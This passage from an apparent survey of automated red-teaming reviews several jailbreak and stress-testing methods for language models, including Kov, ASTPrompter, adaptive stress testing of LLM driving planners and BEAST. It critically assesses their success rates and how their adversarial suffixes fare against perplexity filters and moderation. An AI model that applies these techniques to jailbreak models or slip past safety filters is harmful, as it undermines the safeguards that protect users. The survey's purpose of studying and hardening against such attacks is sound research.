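Unlike GCG, Kov looks ahead, penalises unlikely text and uses the target's replies. Moss compared only the complete method with GCG on GPT-3.5, so any of these differences could explain the extra success, as could having more tries. Zou and colleagues nearly doubled their success rate on GPT-3.5, without any planning, by counting an attack as successful if any of several suffixes worked. A control that scored ten GCG suffixes on the target and kept the best would have used as many target queries as Kov. Moss reports testing GCG's "best suffix" but does not explain how he chose it.

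*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) later included such a control, a version of its search that kept branches at random. This separates the effect of the search's structure from the effect of the score that ranks the branches.

The comparison on the surrogate is cleaner because NGCG and NGCG-TS minimise the same loss on the same model and differ in how they search. According to Moss, NGCG-TS reached a lower total loss than NGCG. It also ended with a lower opening term than GCG, even though GCG minimises only that term. This is Kov's best evidence that planning ahead helps, and it suggests that the single-step searches had been missing suffixes with lower loss.

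But a lower loss on Vicuna is only an intermediate result, and the version of GCG with simulated annealing had little advantage under a stricter judge. Moss did not compare GPT-3.5's replies to suffixes from NGCG and NGCG-TS, which is needed to tell whether NGCG-TS is any different.

Unequal computation is another possible explanation. Moss writes that he ran all methods for a comparable number of iterations to make the comparison fair. One round of NGCG-TS usually needs about one NGCG step, so on the surrogate, equal iterations mean roughly equal computation. This does not hold for the complete method, because each round of the outer search can contain an entire inner search. Moss does not say how he counted the inner searches.

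### The surrogate is still necessary

Kov needs only black-box access to its target, but it also needs white-box access to a surrogate, because it uses the surrogate's gradients to generate every suffix it sends to the target. The target's replies can steer the search towards suffixes that transfer, which is an improvement on sending a single finished suffix. But if no suffix from the surrogate affects the target, the replies provide very little information to guide the outer search.

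The choice of models probably made transfer easier, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Moss used one surrogate and searched against one closed target. His results follow the pattern that Meade and colleagues found, with transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4. We can't tell from these results how well feedback would work on a target less closely related to the surrogate, where a tester would need it most.

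### A moderation score as the reward

Kov scores a reply with OpenAI's moderation tool, which grades text in eleven categories such as harassment, violence and threatening hate speech. The reward is the average of the eleven grades. Moss chose the average over the maximum because he expected the maximum to make the search switch back and forth between kinds of harm. He notes that the score is not a probability.

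Like any judge that gives graded scores, the tool can give the search some direction even while every attempt is failing. It also scores the actual reply, whereas GCG's loss depends only on the opening.

Averaging the grades across categories steers the search toward text that is mildly offensive in many ways rather than text that is extremely harmful in one, although most of the five requests ask for a single kind of harm. A reply graded 0.9 for violence and zero in the other ten categories averages 0.08, while a reply graded 0.2 in every category averages 0.2.

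The categories also describe what a text is like rather than what someone could do with it. A lurid answer with no practical content may score much higher than calm, accurate technical instructions, which may contain little that a moderation tool would grade as violent or hateful. One of the GPT-3.5 replies that Moss prints as an example of violent behaviour describes an imaginary dagger in the style of a sales brochure. OpenAI had reason to want its model to refuse, but the reply would hardly help anyone do harm. The average score is therefore better evidence of offensive language than of help with doing something dangerous.

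Using this tool as the reward also affects what the results imply for ordinary users. Moss sent his requests through OpenAI's API. He reports that many of the attacks did not work in the ChatGPT web interface, because OpenAI ran its moderation filter on the replies there. Kov therefore tested the model without one of the product's main safeguards, and its reward favoured replies that this safeguard was likely to block. Moss shows one example that worked in the web interface, so the filter did not stop every attack.

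Such results are still useful to a developer, since businesses build products on the API and the model should be trained well enough that it doesn't depend entirely on a filter. However, they don't measure how the complete system performs.

### Slightly less noisy noise

The average log-perplexity of Kov's five suffixes was 12.9, compared with 14.3 for GCG's. If Moss used natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of about 400,000 and 1.6 million. Kov's is about a quarter of GCG's, but still very high.

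A model that assigned equal probability to each of 30,000 tokens would give any text a log-perplexity of 10.3. Both sets of suffixes average higher than that, so if the model used to score them had a vocabulary of about this size, it gave a typical suffix token less probability than a uniform guess would. For a rough comparison with ordinary text, the sentence "This film is good" has a log-perplexity of 4.9 under GPT-2. Moss does not name the model behind his averages, but the choice of model is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

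As expected from these numbers, the five suffixes mix unrelated words with stray punctuation, and none is a sentence. A developer reading them would learn little about why they worked. Moss points to one that seems to contain a hint of the agreeing phrase the search was trying to produce, and takes this as a sign that the suffixes are easier to interpret. But Zou and colleagues had already noticed similar fragments in suffixes from GCG, which has no perplexity term.

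A perplexity filter would probably still detect Kov's suffixes, which are measurably more natural than GCG's but still far from anything a user would type. Moss did not test such a filter, but Jain and colleagues' windowed filter caught every GCG suffix they tried, and a drop of 1.4 from such a high starting point gives little reason to expect a different result.

The experiment also cannot show how much the naturalistic constraint weakened the attack. On the surrogate, NGCG-TS achieved both lower perplexity and a more likely opening than GCG, so the constraint did not outweigh the benefit of the better search. But the constraint was mild, and the text it produced was still unreadable. When Jain and colleagues increased the weight of a similar penalty, the success rate fell below that of requests with no suffix. Moss gives no results for a range of values of $\lambda$, so we cannot tell at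 what value Kov's suffixes would have become readable, or whether they would still have worked.

### The search in reverse

Moss also used the outer search to find suffixes that reduce harmful output, in a version he calls the aligned MDP. The reward became the negative of the moderation score, so a reply averaging 0.02 received a higher reward than one averaging 0.20. Kov prompted a language model for a suffix that would make a reply follow ethical guidelines and appended the output, instead of using gradients to generate actions.

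This version lowered the average moderation score on all four models compared with the bare requests. A language model wrote the suffixes, so they were fully readable. Each of the five is a polite sentence asking for an answer in line with ethical principles or professional standards. It also needs no surrogate and no perplexity term, which avoids two of Kov's main limitations. However, its problem is easier than Kov's, because models trained to refuse harmful requests already tend toward the behavior these suffixes ask for.

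The five suffixes are so alike that the search may have contributed little. Moss did not compare them with a sentence written without search, which might have worked just as well. He also tested them only on harmful requests. A suffix that made the model refuse everything would receive a high reward, so a developer would need to know how the suffixes affect the model's answers to harmless questions.

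Moss also did not add a protective suffix to a request that already carried an adversarial one. His results show that a reminder about ethics made replies to plain harmful requests milder, but not that it would defend a model against Kov. Still, the reversed search shows that a developer can use the same states and search procedure to search for safer behaviour by changing the actions and the reward.

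*COMPASS* (2026) later used tree search to protect AI agents that search for information. It starts from red-teaming queries, follows the agent's possible steps to a finished answer, scores whether the attack succeeded, and passes that score back to every earlier step on the path. Developers can use these scores to see which steps tend to lead to a bad answer, whereas the aligned MDP produces only a sentence to append.

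### Little follow-up

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Kov, or results for it on models newer than the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The evidence for the method still comes from the original five requests. Models have changed so much since then that Kov's success on GPT-3.5 and its failure on GPT-4 don't show how it would do today.

Other researchers could rerun at least part of the experiment because Moss released the code. As of September 2025, the code had last changed in February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The catalogue's copy of the documentation describes results on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but the paper lists the January 2024 version. Researchers replicating the work would have to determine which version produced which result, which they could do only while OpenAI still offered both.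 The Vicuna experiments avoid this problem because anyone with a copy of the model can keep using it.

Moss proposed applying the MDP framework to whole prompts as future work, and other researchers have since used MCTS this way. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (2025) treats writing test cases as a planning problem and uses a language model to predict where each choice will lead. In *LLaVAShield*, each action is a conversation turn. Neither method edits a suffix token by token.

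## Adaptive stress testing for likely failures

Unlike Kov's outer search, adaptive stress testing (AST) favours failures that are likely to occur. Engineers developed it for systems such as aircraft and cars, which will nearly always fail if their surroundings are hostile enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driving software could avoid that crash, so developers would learn less from finding it than from finding a crash caused by ordinary traffic and a slightly noisy sensor.

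A team from NASA, Stanford and other institutions used AST on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They looked for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could come dangerously close, and reported the results to the developers. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars, electric ferries and planning systems built on language models.

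### Failure first, likelihood second

AST runs the system under test inside a simulator. At each step the search picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, and the system responds. A model of the environment gives the probability of each disturbance. The aim is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

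where $s_t$ is the state of the simulator at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $E$ is the set of failure states. To turn this into an MDP, AST uses a reward with three cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, for example how far apart two aircraft were at their closest. The miss distance distinguishes between unsuccessful runs, as a graded judge's score does. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so a run's rewards add up to its log-probability plus the bonus or penalty at the end.

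The table shows three invented runs with a bonus of 10.

| Run | Probability of each disturbance | Log-probability | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001 | -8.3 | Crash | 1.7 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | -5.5 | Crash | 4.5 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | -2.1 | Misses by 2 | -4.1 |

The search selects B, which is 16 times as probable as A. Without the bonus, the totals would be -8.3, -5.5 and -4.1, and the search would select the run without a crash. The bonus therefore has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss. The search then ranks failures by likelihood alone, regardless of severity. AST also sets the discount factor to 1, because otherwise an unlikely disturbance would be penalized less the later it occurred.

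Adaptive stress testing (AST) can treat the system under test as a black box, but it still needs the probability of each disturbance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* notes that the environment may therefore have to be white-box. Aviation engineers can model wind or air traffic from data and expert knowledge, but there is no agreed model of what people will type into a chatbot. Anyone who applies AST to a language model has to choose a substitute, and that choice determines what counts as likely.

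A variant called differential AST runs two systems side by side and looks for likely failures that occur in only one of them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* recommends it for checking a new version against the previous one. Language-model developers need to make the same comparison each time they update a model.

### A reward for likely unsafe text

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model, the adversary, to write likely text that leads a target model to write something unsafe. The target models are pretrained models without chat training, which continue whatever text they receive and have not learned to refuse requests. The adversary adds a passage to an ordinary Reddit conversation, the target continues from there, and the two take turns. Hardy and colleagues published a revised version of the paper at a conference in November 2025.

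The reward for one exchange is

$$R = \underbrace{\alpha \, u(s')}_{\text{reply}} + \underbrace{\zeta \, u(a, s')}_{\text{input and reply}} + \underbrace{\lambda \, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{|a|}}_{\text{likelihood of input}}$$

where $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the adversary's text, $|a|$ is its length in tokens and $s'$ is the target's reply. The function $u$ is the probability that the text is unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Hardy and colleagues score the input and reply together as well as the reply alone, because two passages can be harmless separately and harmful in combination. The last term is the negative of the input's log-perplexity, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The paper writes this weight as $\gamma$, but it has nothing to do with the discount factor.

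Suppose $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are both 1. One input scores 0.9 on both unsafety measures but has a log-perplexity of 8, while another scores 0.4 and 0.5 with a log-perplexity of 3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.0 and 0.6, so the strange input ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are -2.2 and -0.6, so the ordinary input ranks higher even though its reply is probably safe.

The original AST reward avoids that second outcome by adding a large bonus for failures. Hardy and colleagues argue that the unsafety terms will dominate in practice because an adversary that stays fluent rarely produces very unlikely text.

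Dividing by length also changes the meaning of "likely". If every token has a probability of 0.05, a 10-token passage and a 30-token passage receive the same score, although the shorter one is about $10^{26}$ times as probable. The division keeps the reward from strongly favouring very short inputs, but it means that ASTPrompter looks for failures after ordinary-sounding text, which is a looser aim than finding the most probable failure.

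The environment model is the target itself, because $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the target would have written the adversary's passage. This makes sense for a pretrained model continuing its own output, since the model could produce the same passage without an adversary. The probability is a poorer guide to what people write. In the paper's main test, it rated a set of human-written prompts as less natural than text from an untuned copy of the target, with an average log-perplexity of 4.28 compared with 3.07.

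Training the adversary also requires the target's token probabilities, to calculate the likelihood term.

### Training on ranked pairs

Hardy and colleagues took 3,103 samples from a Reddit collection and removed any that Llama Guard rated as more likely unsafe than safe. This was to make sure that unsafe replies came from the adversary's contribution and not from the starting text. Training then repeats four steps:

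1. The adversary writes two different continuations of the same conversation.
2. The target replies to each.
3. The reward ranks the two exchanges, and the higher one becomes the winner.
4. Training makes the adversary more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser.

The next turn continues from both exchanges, so three turns produce seven pairs from each Reddit sample (one, then two, then four). The team collects new pairs as the adversary improves, so training reflects how the target responds to better inputs.

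The fourth step uses a method called identity preference optimisation, which minimises

$$\left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \, p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^- \mid x) \, p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right]^2$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y^+$ the winner, $y^-$ the loser, $p_\theta$ the adversary in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the adversary towards the winner. A value of 2, for instance, means that the odds of writing the winner instead of the loser are 7.4 times what they were at the start. The loss is lowest when the shift equals $1/(2\beta)$, so training stops pushing at that point. This limit helps the adversary learn new behaviour without losing its ability to write fluent text.

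The loss depends only on which exchange in a pair has the higher reward, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 1.

Unlike Kov's tree search, ASTPrompter's training follows every branch of the conversation instead of choosing between them. The formula ranks each pair by the reward for a single exchange, so an opening that looks harmless but leads to an unsafe reply two turns later gets no credit for that reply. AST, by contrast, adds up the rewards over the whole run. However, ASTPrompter does nearly all its work during training, so the trained adversary can write a new input in one pass without further search.

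### Results on Llama-3.1 8B

For the main test, Hardy and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1 8B to attack a frozen copy of the same model, then ran both for three turns, starting from held-out Reddit samples. They compared this attacker with four other sources of adversarial text: a copy of Llama fine-tuned on openings known to lead to toxic text, an untuned copy, AdvPrompter (an earlier method that also trains a model to write adversarial inputs) and BAD, the set of human-written prompts.

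| Source of inputs | Unsafe replies | Unsafe exchanges | Average log-perplexity of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 57.1% | 3.67 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 7.4% | 19.0% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7% | 13.0% | 4.42 |
| BAD | 3.0% | 2.7% | 4.28 |
| Untuned Llama | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter's success rate is more than five times that of the best baseline, and its inputs are close to ordinary model output. They have a log-perplexity of 3.67, or a perplexity of about 39, compared with 21 for the untuned model. The highest log-perplexity of any ASTPrompter input was 7.6, while the untuned model occasionally produced text above 14. A perplexity filter that passed everything the untuned model wrote would therefore have passed all of ASTPrompter's inputs.

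The abstract reports a success rate 5.1 times higher with inputs 2.1 times more likely, but these figures appear to come from comparisons with different baselines. ASTPrompter's inputs are 2.1 times more likely per token than AdvPrompter's, while its success rate is about five times that of the fine-tuned Llama, whose inputs were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The comparison with the fine-tuned Llama is more informative because ASTPrompter drew on the same dataset during training, so the ranked pairs are a plausible source of most of the gain.

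AdvPrompter and BAD were at a disadvantage. Researchers built BAD to provoke chatbots in dialogue, so its prompts may be poorly suited to a model that only continues Reddit threads.

The column for whole exchanges includes the adversary's words. In at least 18% of exchanges, Llama Guard flagged the combined text but not the reply alone. In some of these, two harmless passages may have become harmful together, as Hardy and colleagues intended. In others, the adversary may have written something unsafe itself, which also earns reward. The 39.0% is therefore the better measure of the target's failures, although it counts replies, not requests. Each conversation has three replies, so the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply cannot be lower than 39.0% and is probably higher.

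Hardy and colleagues report that the adversary drew unsafe replies from Llama by steering conversations towards divisive politics or sex, or by introducing profanity. If it did none of these in the first turn, it usually did at least one by the third. Llama's unsafe replies often contained no slurs or swearing, so a filter that looks for particular words would have missed many of them.

### The trade-off between likelihood and success

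Hardy and colleagues repeated the training with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and plotted average log-perplexity against average unsafety, which gave a curve they call an efficient frontier. An adversary on this curve can produce more unsafe replies only by writing less likely text. A developer could use the low-$\lambda$ end to look for worst cases and the high-$\lambda$ end to look for failures that might occur in ordinary use.

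This is better evidence about naturalistic constraints than Kov's because it covers a range of weights. It shows that the constraint makes the adversary less effective, but an adversary writing fairly ordinary text still did far better than every baseline. Changing the weight had no clear effect on the adversary's strategies, so the weight seems to affect how often the target fails more than how it fails.

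A second plot seems to contradict the first. When Hardy and colleagues grouped inputs by perplexity, the more likely inputs succeeded more often with every method. They write in the caption that more likely text has a higher chance of being sampled. That would explain why there are more such inputs, but not why a larger share of them succeed.

The two results are compatible if topic and fluency have separate effects. The target would not predict a turn from gardening to sex or politics, so an adversary that makes such turns more often has a higher average perplexity. After the turn, a clear sentence probably works better than a garbled one. Hardy and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but they cite earlier work in which simple instructions were the most effective prompts.

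No point on the curve estimates how often the model would fail in use. The closest figure is the untuned model's 2.6%, which comes from sampling without search, but it applies only to Llama continuing Reddit threads in its own style.

### One run, one classifier, no chat models

Every figure in the main comparison comes from a single random seed. Random variation in the sampled replies is unlikely to explain a gap between 39.0% and 7.4%, but another training run could have produced a better or worse adversary. The Llama target's replies to the Llama adversary have an average unsafety of 0.43 in the main test and 0.23 in the transfer test. Hardy and colleagues do not explain this difference, which might come from a different weight or a different training run.

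Llama Guard also screened the Reddit samples, supplied the training reward and scored the final results. An adversary trained against a classifier can learn to exploit its mistakes, and the same classifier will count those mistakes as successes when it scores the results. Scoring the replies with a second classifier, or having people read a sample, would have shown how much of the 39.0% was real.

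The most important limit is that the tested models had no chat training. Llama-3.1 8B without chat training hasn't been taught to refuse, and its likeliest continuation of a crude or hateful passage is often more of the same. Hardy and colleagues chose such models because they are interested in making models safer during pretraining. They leave chat models to future work, so the results don't show whether likely text of this kind would get past a chat model's refusal training.

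### Why the Mistral adversary did so well

To test transfer, Hardy and colleagues trained four adversaries, each against a frozen copy of itself, and then tested each one against all four models. The table shows the average unsafety of the target's replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target | Llama adversary | Mistral adversary | Qwen adversary | TinyLlama adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
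| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| TinyLlama | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Unlike GCG's suffixes, the adversaries worked almost as well on new targets as on their original ones. But the table also shows that the choice of target made little difference. Replies to the Mistral adversary were about three times as unsafe as replies to the Llama adversary, whichever model was replying.

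Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers did less safety work in pretraining, such as filtering its data. That would explain a weak target better than a strong adversary. But Mistral was not a weak target, since it had the lowest score of the four models against each of the other three adversaries.

Their suspicion could still be right for another reason. The Mistral adversary began as a copy of Mistral, so if Mistral was trained on more unfiltered text, the copy may have been more likely to write unsafe passages, which any model that continues text would then extend. If so, the results reflect the adversaries' own tendencies to write unsafe text more than weaknesses in the targets. Training an adversary from the same starting model against all four targets would help to settle this.

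### Hardening GPT-2

Hardy and colleagues argue that likely failures make good training examples, citing research in which models learned better from low-perplexity text. To test this, they paired an adversary's continuations with an untuned model's and trained GPT-2 to prefer the untuned model's. They then measured average unsafety on two sets of prompts.

| Prompts | GPT-2's replies, before and after | Whole exchange, before and after |
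|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.082 to 0.046 (down 44%) | 0.239 to 0.204 (down 15%) |
| Second set | 0.160 to 0.076 (down 53%) | 0.494 to 0.436 (down 12%) |

After the training, GPT-2's replies were about half as unsafe. The conversations as a whole improved much less and still contained most of the harmful text, as one would expect, since the training did not change the adversary's unsafe turns.

This test used the TinyLlama adversary, by far the weakest of the four in the transfer test. Hardy and colleagues did not try the Mistral adversary on the hardened model or report whether GPT-2 still wrote ordinary text as well as before. They call the investigation preliminary.

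### Ordinary changes to a driving prompt

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026), at the University of Illinois, used AST to look for a different kind of failure. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, a language model drives a simulated car on a motorway. The model reads the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the car and the five nearest vehicles, then picks one of five actions: speed up, slow down, carry on, or move one lane left or right.

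The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes how the prompt describes it. It has nine possible changes:

- tell the model to drive conservatively, or tell it to drive aggressively;
- remove one of the four kinds of sensor reading;
- remove the examples of past decisions;
- add noise to the numbers;
- shuffle the order of the details.

These rules are the study's naturalistic constraint. They mimic variations that occur in real vehicles, such as a failed sensor or a developer's choice of wording, so the search needs no perplexity term. The search also needs only the model's replies, which Chakraborty and colleagues contrast with ASTPrompter's need for token probabilities.

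However, the reward has no likelihood term either. Losing three sensors at once earns the same reward as shuffling a list if the model then behaves equally badly. The authors suggest adding a penalty for less likely sensor failures. Without this penalty, the method finds bad cases among plausible ones but does not rank them by how often they would occur.

### What the search rewards

At each new combination of changes, the search collects five replies from the model. Two of the study's three scores measure how much those replies disagree. The better known is Shannon entropy, here scaled to run from 0 to 1:

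$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{a} \frac{C_a}{N} \log \frac{C_a}{N}$$

where $C_a$ is the number of replies that chose action $a$ and $N$ is the number of replies. If all five agree, $H$ is 0. If four choose to slow down and one to speed up, it is 0.31, and if all five differ it is 1. A model that confidently drives into another car every time would also score 0, so the third score uses the simulator's own measure of good driving, which rewards speed and penalises collisions.

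The reward for each change is the rise or fall in the score:

$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k)$$

where $U$ is whichever score the tester has chosen. If successive changes take the score from 0 to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.9, the rewards are 0.5, -0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. Without a discount, the middle steps cancel out and only the final score matters, unlike in Kov.

The nine changes allow 240 prompts, because there are 15 ways to leave at least one sensor working and 16 combinations of the other settings. The changes can occur in 17,320 orders, but order makes no difference to the finished prompt. For example, removing the speed and the position gives the same text whichever is removed first. The tree therefore contains many more sequences than there are prompts to test, and a tester with a modest budget could try every prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that covering 20 moments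 would cost about $95 with Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices. Tree search would be more useful with a longer list of changes, since each new on-or-off change doubles the number of prompts.

### A quarter of the prompts

Chakraborty and colleagues ran MCTS with entropy as the score on three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Qwen 3 8B). They left out DeepSeek-R1 14B, which they had tested by hand, because it was too slow. For each model they chose 20 varied moments and compared a full search with two that covered only about 60 of the 240 prompts. The table shows the share of visited prompts for which the five replies included at least three different actions.

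| Search | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: 1,000 rounds, up to 7 changes | 61% | 53% | 24% |
| Partial: 100 rounds, up to 5 changes | 61% | 51% | 27% |
| Partial: 64 rounds, up to 7 changes | 64% | 54% | 18% |

Qwen was much steadier than the other two models in all three searches. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can describe a model about as well as a full one, with a quarter of the resources. This is useful to a developer choosing between models.

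This is weaker evidence that MCTS is good at finding failures. If the search favored unstable prompts, the prompts it visited should include a higher share of them than the full set does. In most of the partial searches, the share was about the same as in the full set, as would be expected from drawing a quarter of the prompts at random. The conference version therefore includes two random searches as controls, each allowed to visit as many prompts as MCTS.

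Planning ahead is worthwhile only if changes interact, and the study offers some evidence that they do. At one moment on the road, with a conservative prompt, no examples and shuffled details, all five of Llama's replies agreed. When the lane information was also removed, they disagreed almost completely. With a different combination of changes, removing the lane information turned strong disagreement into full agreement. But these are among the most extreme cases in the tree, and each score comes from only five replies sampled with some randomness, so chance probably exaggerates the differences.

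The effects also varied by situation. When another car was merging close by, Qwen's choices became less consistent if the prompt left out positions or speeds, and 33 prompts led it to give three or more different actions. Adding noise tended to make its choices more consistent. In another scene, with the car already in the right-hand lane, Qwen slowed down regardless of what the prompt contained.

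Disagreement isn't always a fault. A human driver who couldn't see how fast the other cars were going would also be unsure what to do. The paper acknowledges this and suggests using the results to decide when a vehicle should hand over to a safer controller. Decisions that change when the prompt is shuffled are harder to excuse, since the shuffled prompt contains the same facts. In the manual tests, shuffling drastically affected how often models changed their decisions, with or without noise.

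### From frozen moments to new roads

The team then used the 20 trees to choose prompts for scenes the search had not covered. For each new scene, they found the most similar one in their collection and used its tree. Prompts that had caused disagreement before tended to do so again, most clearly for Qwen. The choice of prompt mattered less for Llama and Dolphin because they were very inconsistent under any prompt.

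Causing crashes was harder. Over ten drives with Qwen, prompts that the search had marked as dangerous did not reliably lead to collisions, which the authors attribute to having only 20 trees. Some prompts marked as good for driving led to crashes because the simulator rewards speed and the car went too fast. The third score has this weakness because it rates a slow, safe choice below a fast one until the moment of impact.

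Attempts to predict which new scenes would make a model uncertain gave inconsistent results. Chakraborty and colleagues report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a prediction ranks a scene the model is uncertain about above one it is certain about. Guessing gives 50%. With entropy as the score, Qwen's full search reached 85% and its 64-round search 69%. With the other measure of disagreement, the full search reached 70% and the 64-round search 87%. For Llama, the 64-round search did worse than guessing on both measures. These inconsistencies suggest that the test was too small to show which search best predicts uncertainty.

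Early tests also covered a simulated lunar lander and a robot moving through a crowd. In one lander scene, leaving out the position consistently led to poor landing decisions. In a crowd scene, many of the changed prompts led Qwen to choose actions that moved the robot away from its goal, towards people, or above the speed limit.

The driving tests suggest some caution about surrogates. The four models drove differently, and the same instruction could have opposite effects. Telling the models to drive aggressively made all of them faster except Qwen, which instead became more aggressive when given examples of past decisions. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that testers cannot use one model as a proxy for another. ASTPrompter's adversaries transferred easily between models, but they were searching for unsafe text that almost any pretrained model would continue. Testers may have to search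 the target model itself to find failures that depend on how it weighs its instructions.

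## Readable suffixes without gradients

Kov uses gradients from a surrogate model to propose suffixes, but its perplexity penalty was too weak to make them readable. A method without gradients needs another source of candidates, and that source largely determines how natural the suffixes are. Candidates written by a language model tend to resemble sentences, unlike most random combinations of words.

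### Letting the target suggest the words

BEAST, the beam search that Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) present in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, draws its candidate tokens from the target model itself. It randomly samples a few tokens according to the probabilities that the target assigns to each possible next token after the request. It then scores the request with each sampled token appended, keeps the best few results and repeats.

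The score is the perplexity of an opening in which the model agrees to the request:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $x$ is the request with the suffix so far and $t_1$ to $t_d$ are the tokens of the opening. BEAST minimises the perplexity of the reply the tester wants and puts no penalty on the perplexity of the suffix. For a given opening, the formula ranks suffixes in the same order as GCG's loss, because it is the exponential of that loss divided by $d$.

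The suffix stays fairly natural only because BEAST samples likely tokens more often, and this protection weakens as the search considers more candidates. Suppose BEAST is extending ten partial suffixes and draws ten tokens for each, and that each suffix could continue with an odd token that has a probability of 1% and would lower the loss. The chance of drawing the odd token is about 10% for any one suffix, but about 63% for at least one of the ten. If the odd token is drawn, the search will keep it, because it selects on the loss alone.

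Sadasivan and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a wider beam succeeds more often but takes longer and produces less readable suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, a narrow beam succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds each, and a wide one on 98% in under three minutes.

BEAST needs no gradients, but it uses the target's token probabilities to propose tokens and to score them. Casper and colleagues would therefore class it as grey-box. To attack a closed model that returns only text, a tester would have to run BEAST on a surrogate and hope the suffix transfers.

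### One minute per request

Sadasivan and colleagues gave each method one minute per request on one GPU, using the first 100 requests in AdvBench. The table compares the attack success rates, in per cent, of BEAST with those of PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the whole request.

| Target | Request alone | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 44 |
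| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 60 |
| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia complied with nearly every request even without a suffix, so their results can't be used to compare the methods. Llama 2 resisted every method. The time limit also favours BEAST, which was designed for speed. A gradient-based method that penalises perplexity had a 20% success rate on Vicuna-7B after one minute, but it reaches about 70% when given its usual running time of over an hour per request.

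Sadasivan and colleagues tested how natural BEAST's suffixes were by applying a perplexity filter, with its threshold set at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. With one minute per request, the filter lowered BEAST's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%. Similar filters caught nearly every GCG suffix, so BEAST's suffixes are much more natural by this measure. With two minutes per request, the success rate was 96% without the filter and still 70% with it, so the extra minute seems to have added only successes that the filter removed.

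Boreiko and colleagues later re-tested BEAST on ten open models and found an average success rate of only 10%. On Vicuna-13B it was 32%, compared with 82% in the original test. The re-test used different requests and gave every model a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that stressed safety. It also generated one reply per input and had a trained classifier judge it, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues had generated five replies and counted a success if any of them lacked a stock refusal phrase. A smaller budget does not explain the drop, because the re-test gave BEAST more computation than the original minute.

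The system prompt, the choice of requests and the four extra replies are more likely explanations for the gap than the refusal-phrase test. When Sadasivan and colleagues showed 50 of Vicuna-7B's replies to paid raters, the raters judged 96% to be real failures, close to the 98% from that test.

The re-test also helps show how a naturalistic constraint affects attacks. With Boreiko and colleagues' filter, which is looser than the one in the original test, BEAST averaged 10% and GCG averaged 24%. PRS, a random search that works inside a handwritten template, fell from 89% to 82%. The methods designed without regard to readability therefore stayed ahead of BEAST under the filter, although text that passes it can be unreadable.

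Sadasivan and colleagues did not ask people to rate the suffixes. Many of the printed examples begin plausibly and then break down into word fragments, stray punctuation or a second language. Choosing each token because it is fairly likely to follow the previous ones does not make the suffix coherent as a whole.

BEAST can also search for suffixes that cause wrong answers instead of harmful ones, by looking for those that make the target's own reply as improbable as possible. On a set of questions that people often get wrong, raters judged 37% of Vicuna-7B's answers incorrect without a suffix and 52% with one. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 41% and 53%. Llama 2's safety training had limited BEAST to a 9% success rate on harmful requests, but the model's accuracy still fell nearly as much as Vicuna's.

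### Choosing which suggestions to try

GASP needs only the target's replies. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, define the task as a constrained optimisation problem:

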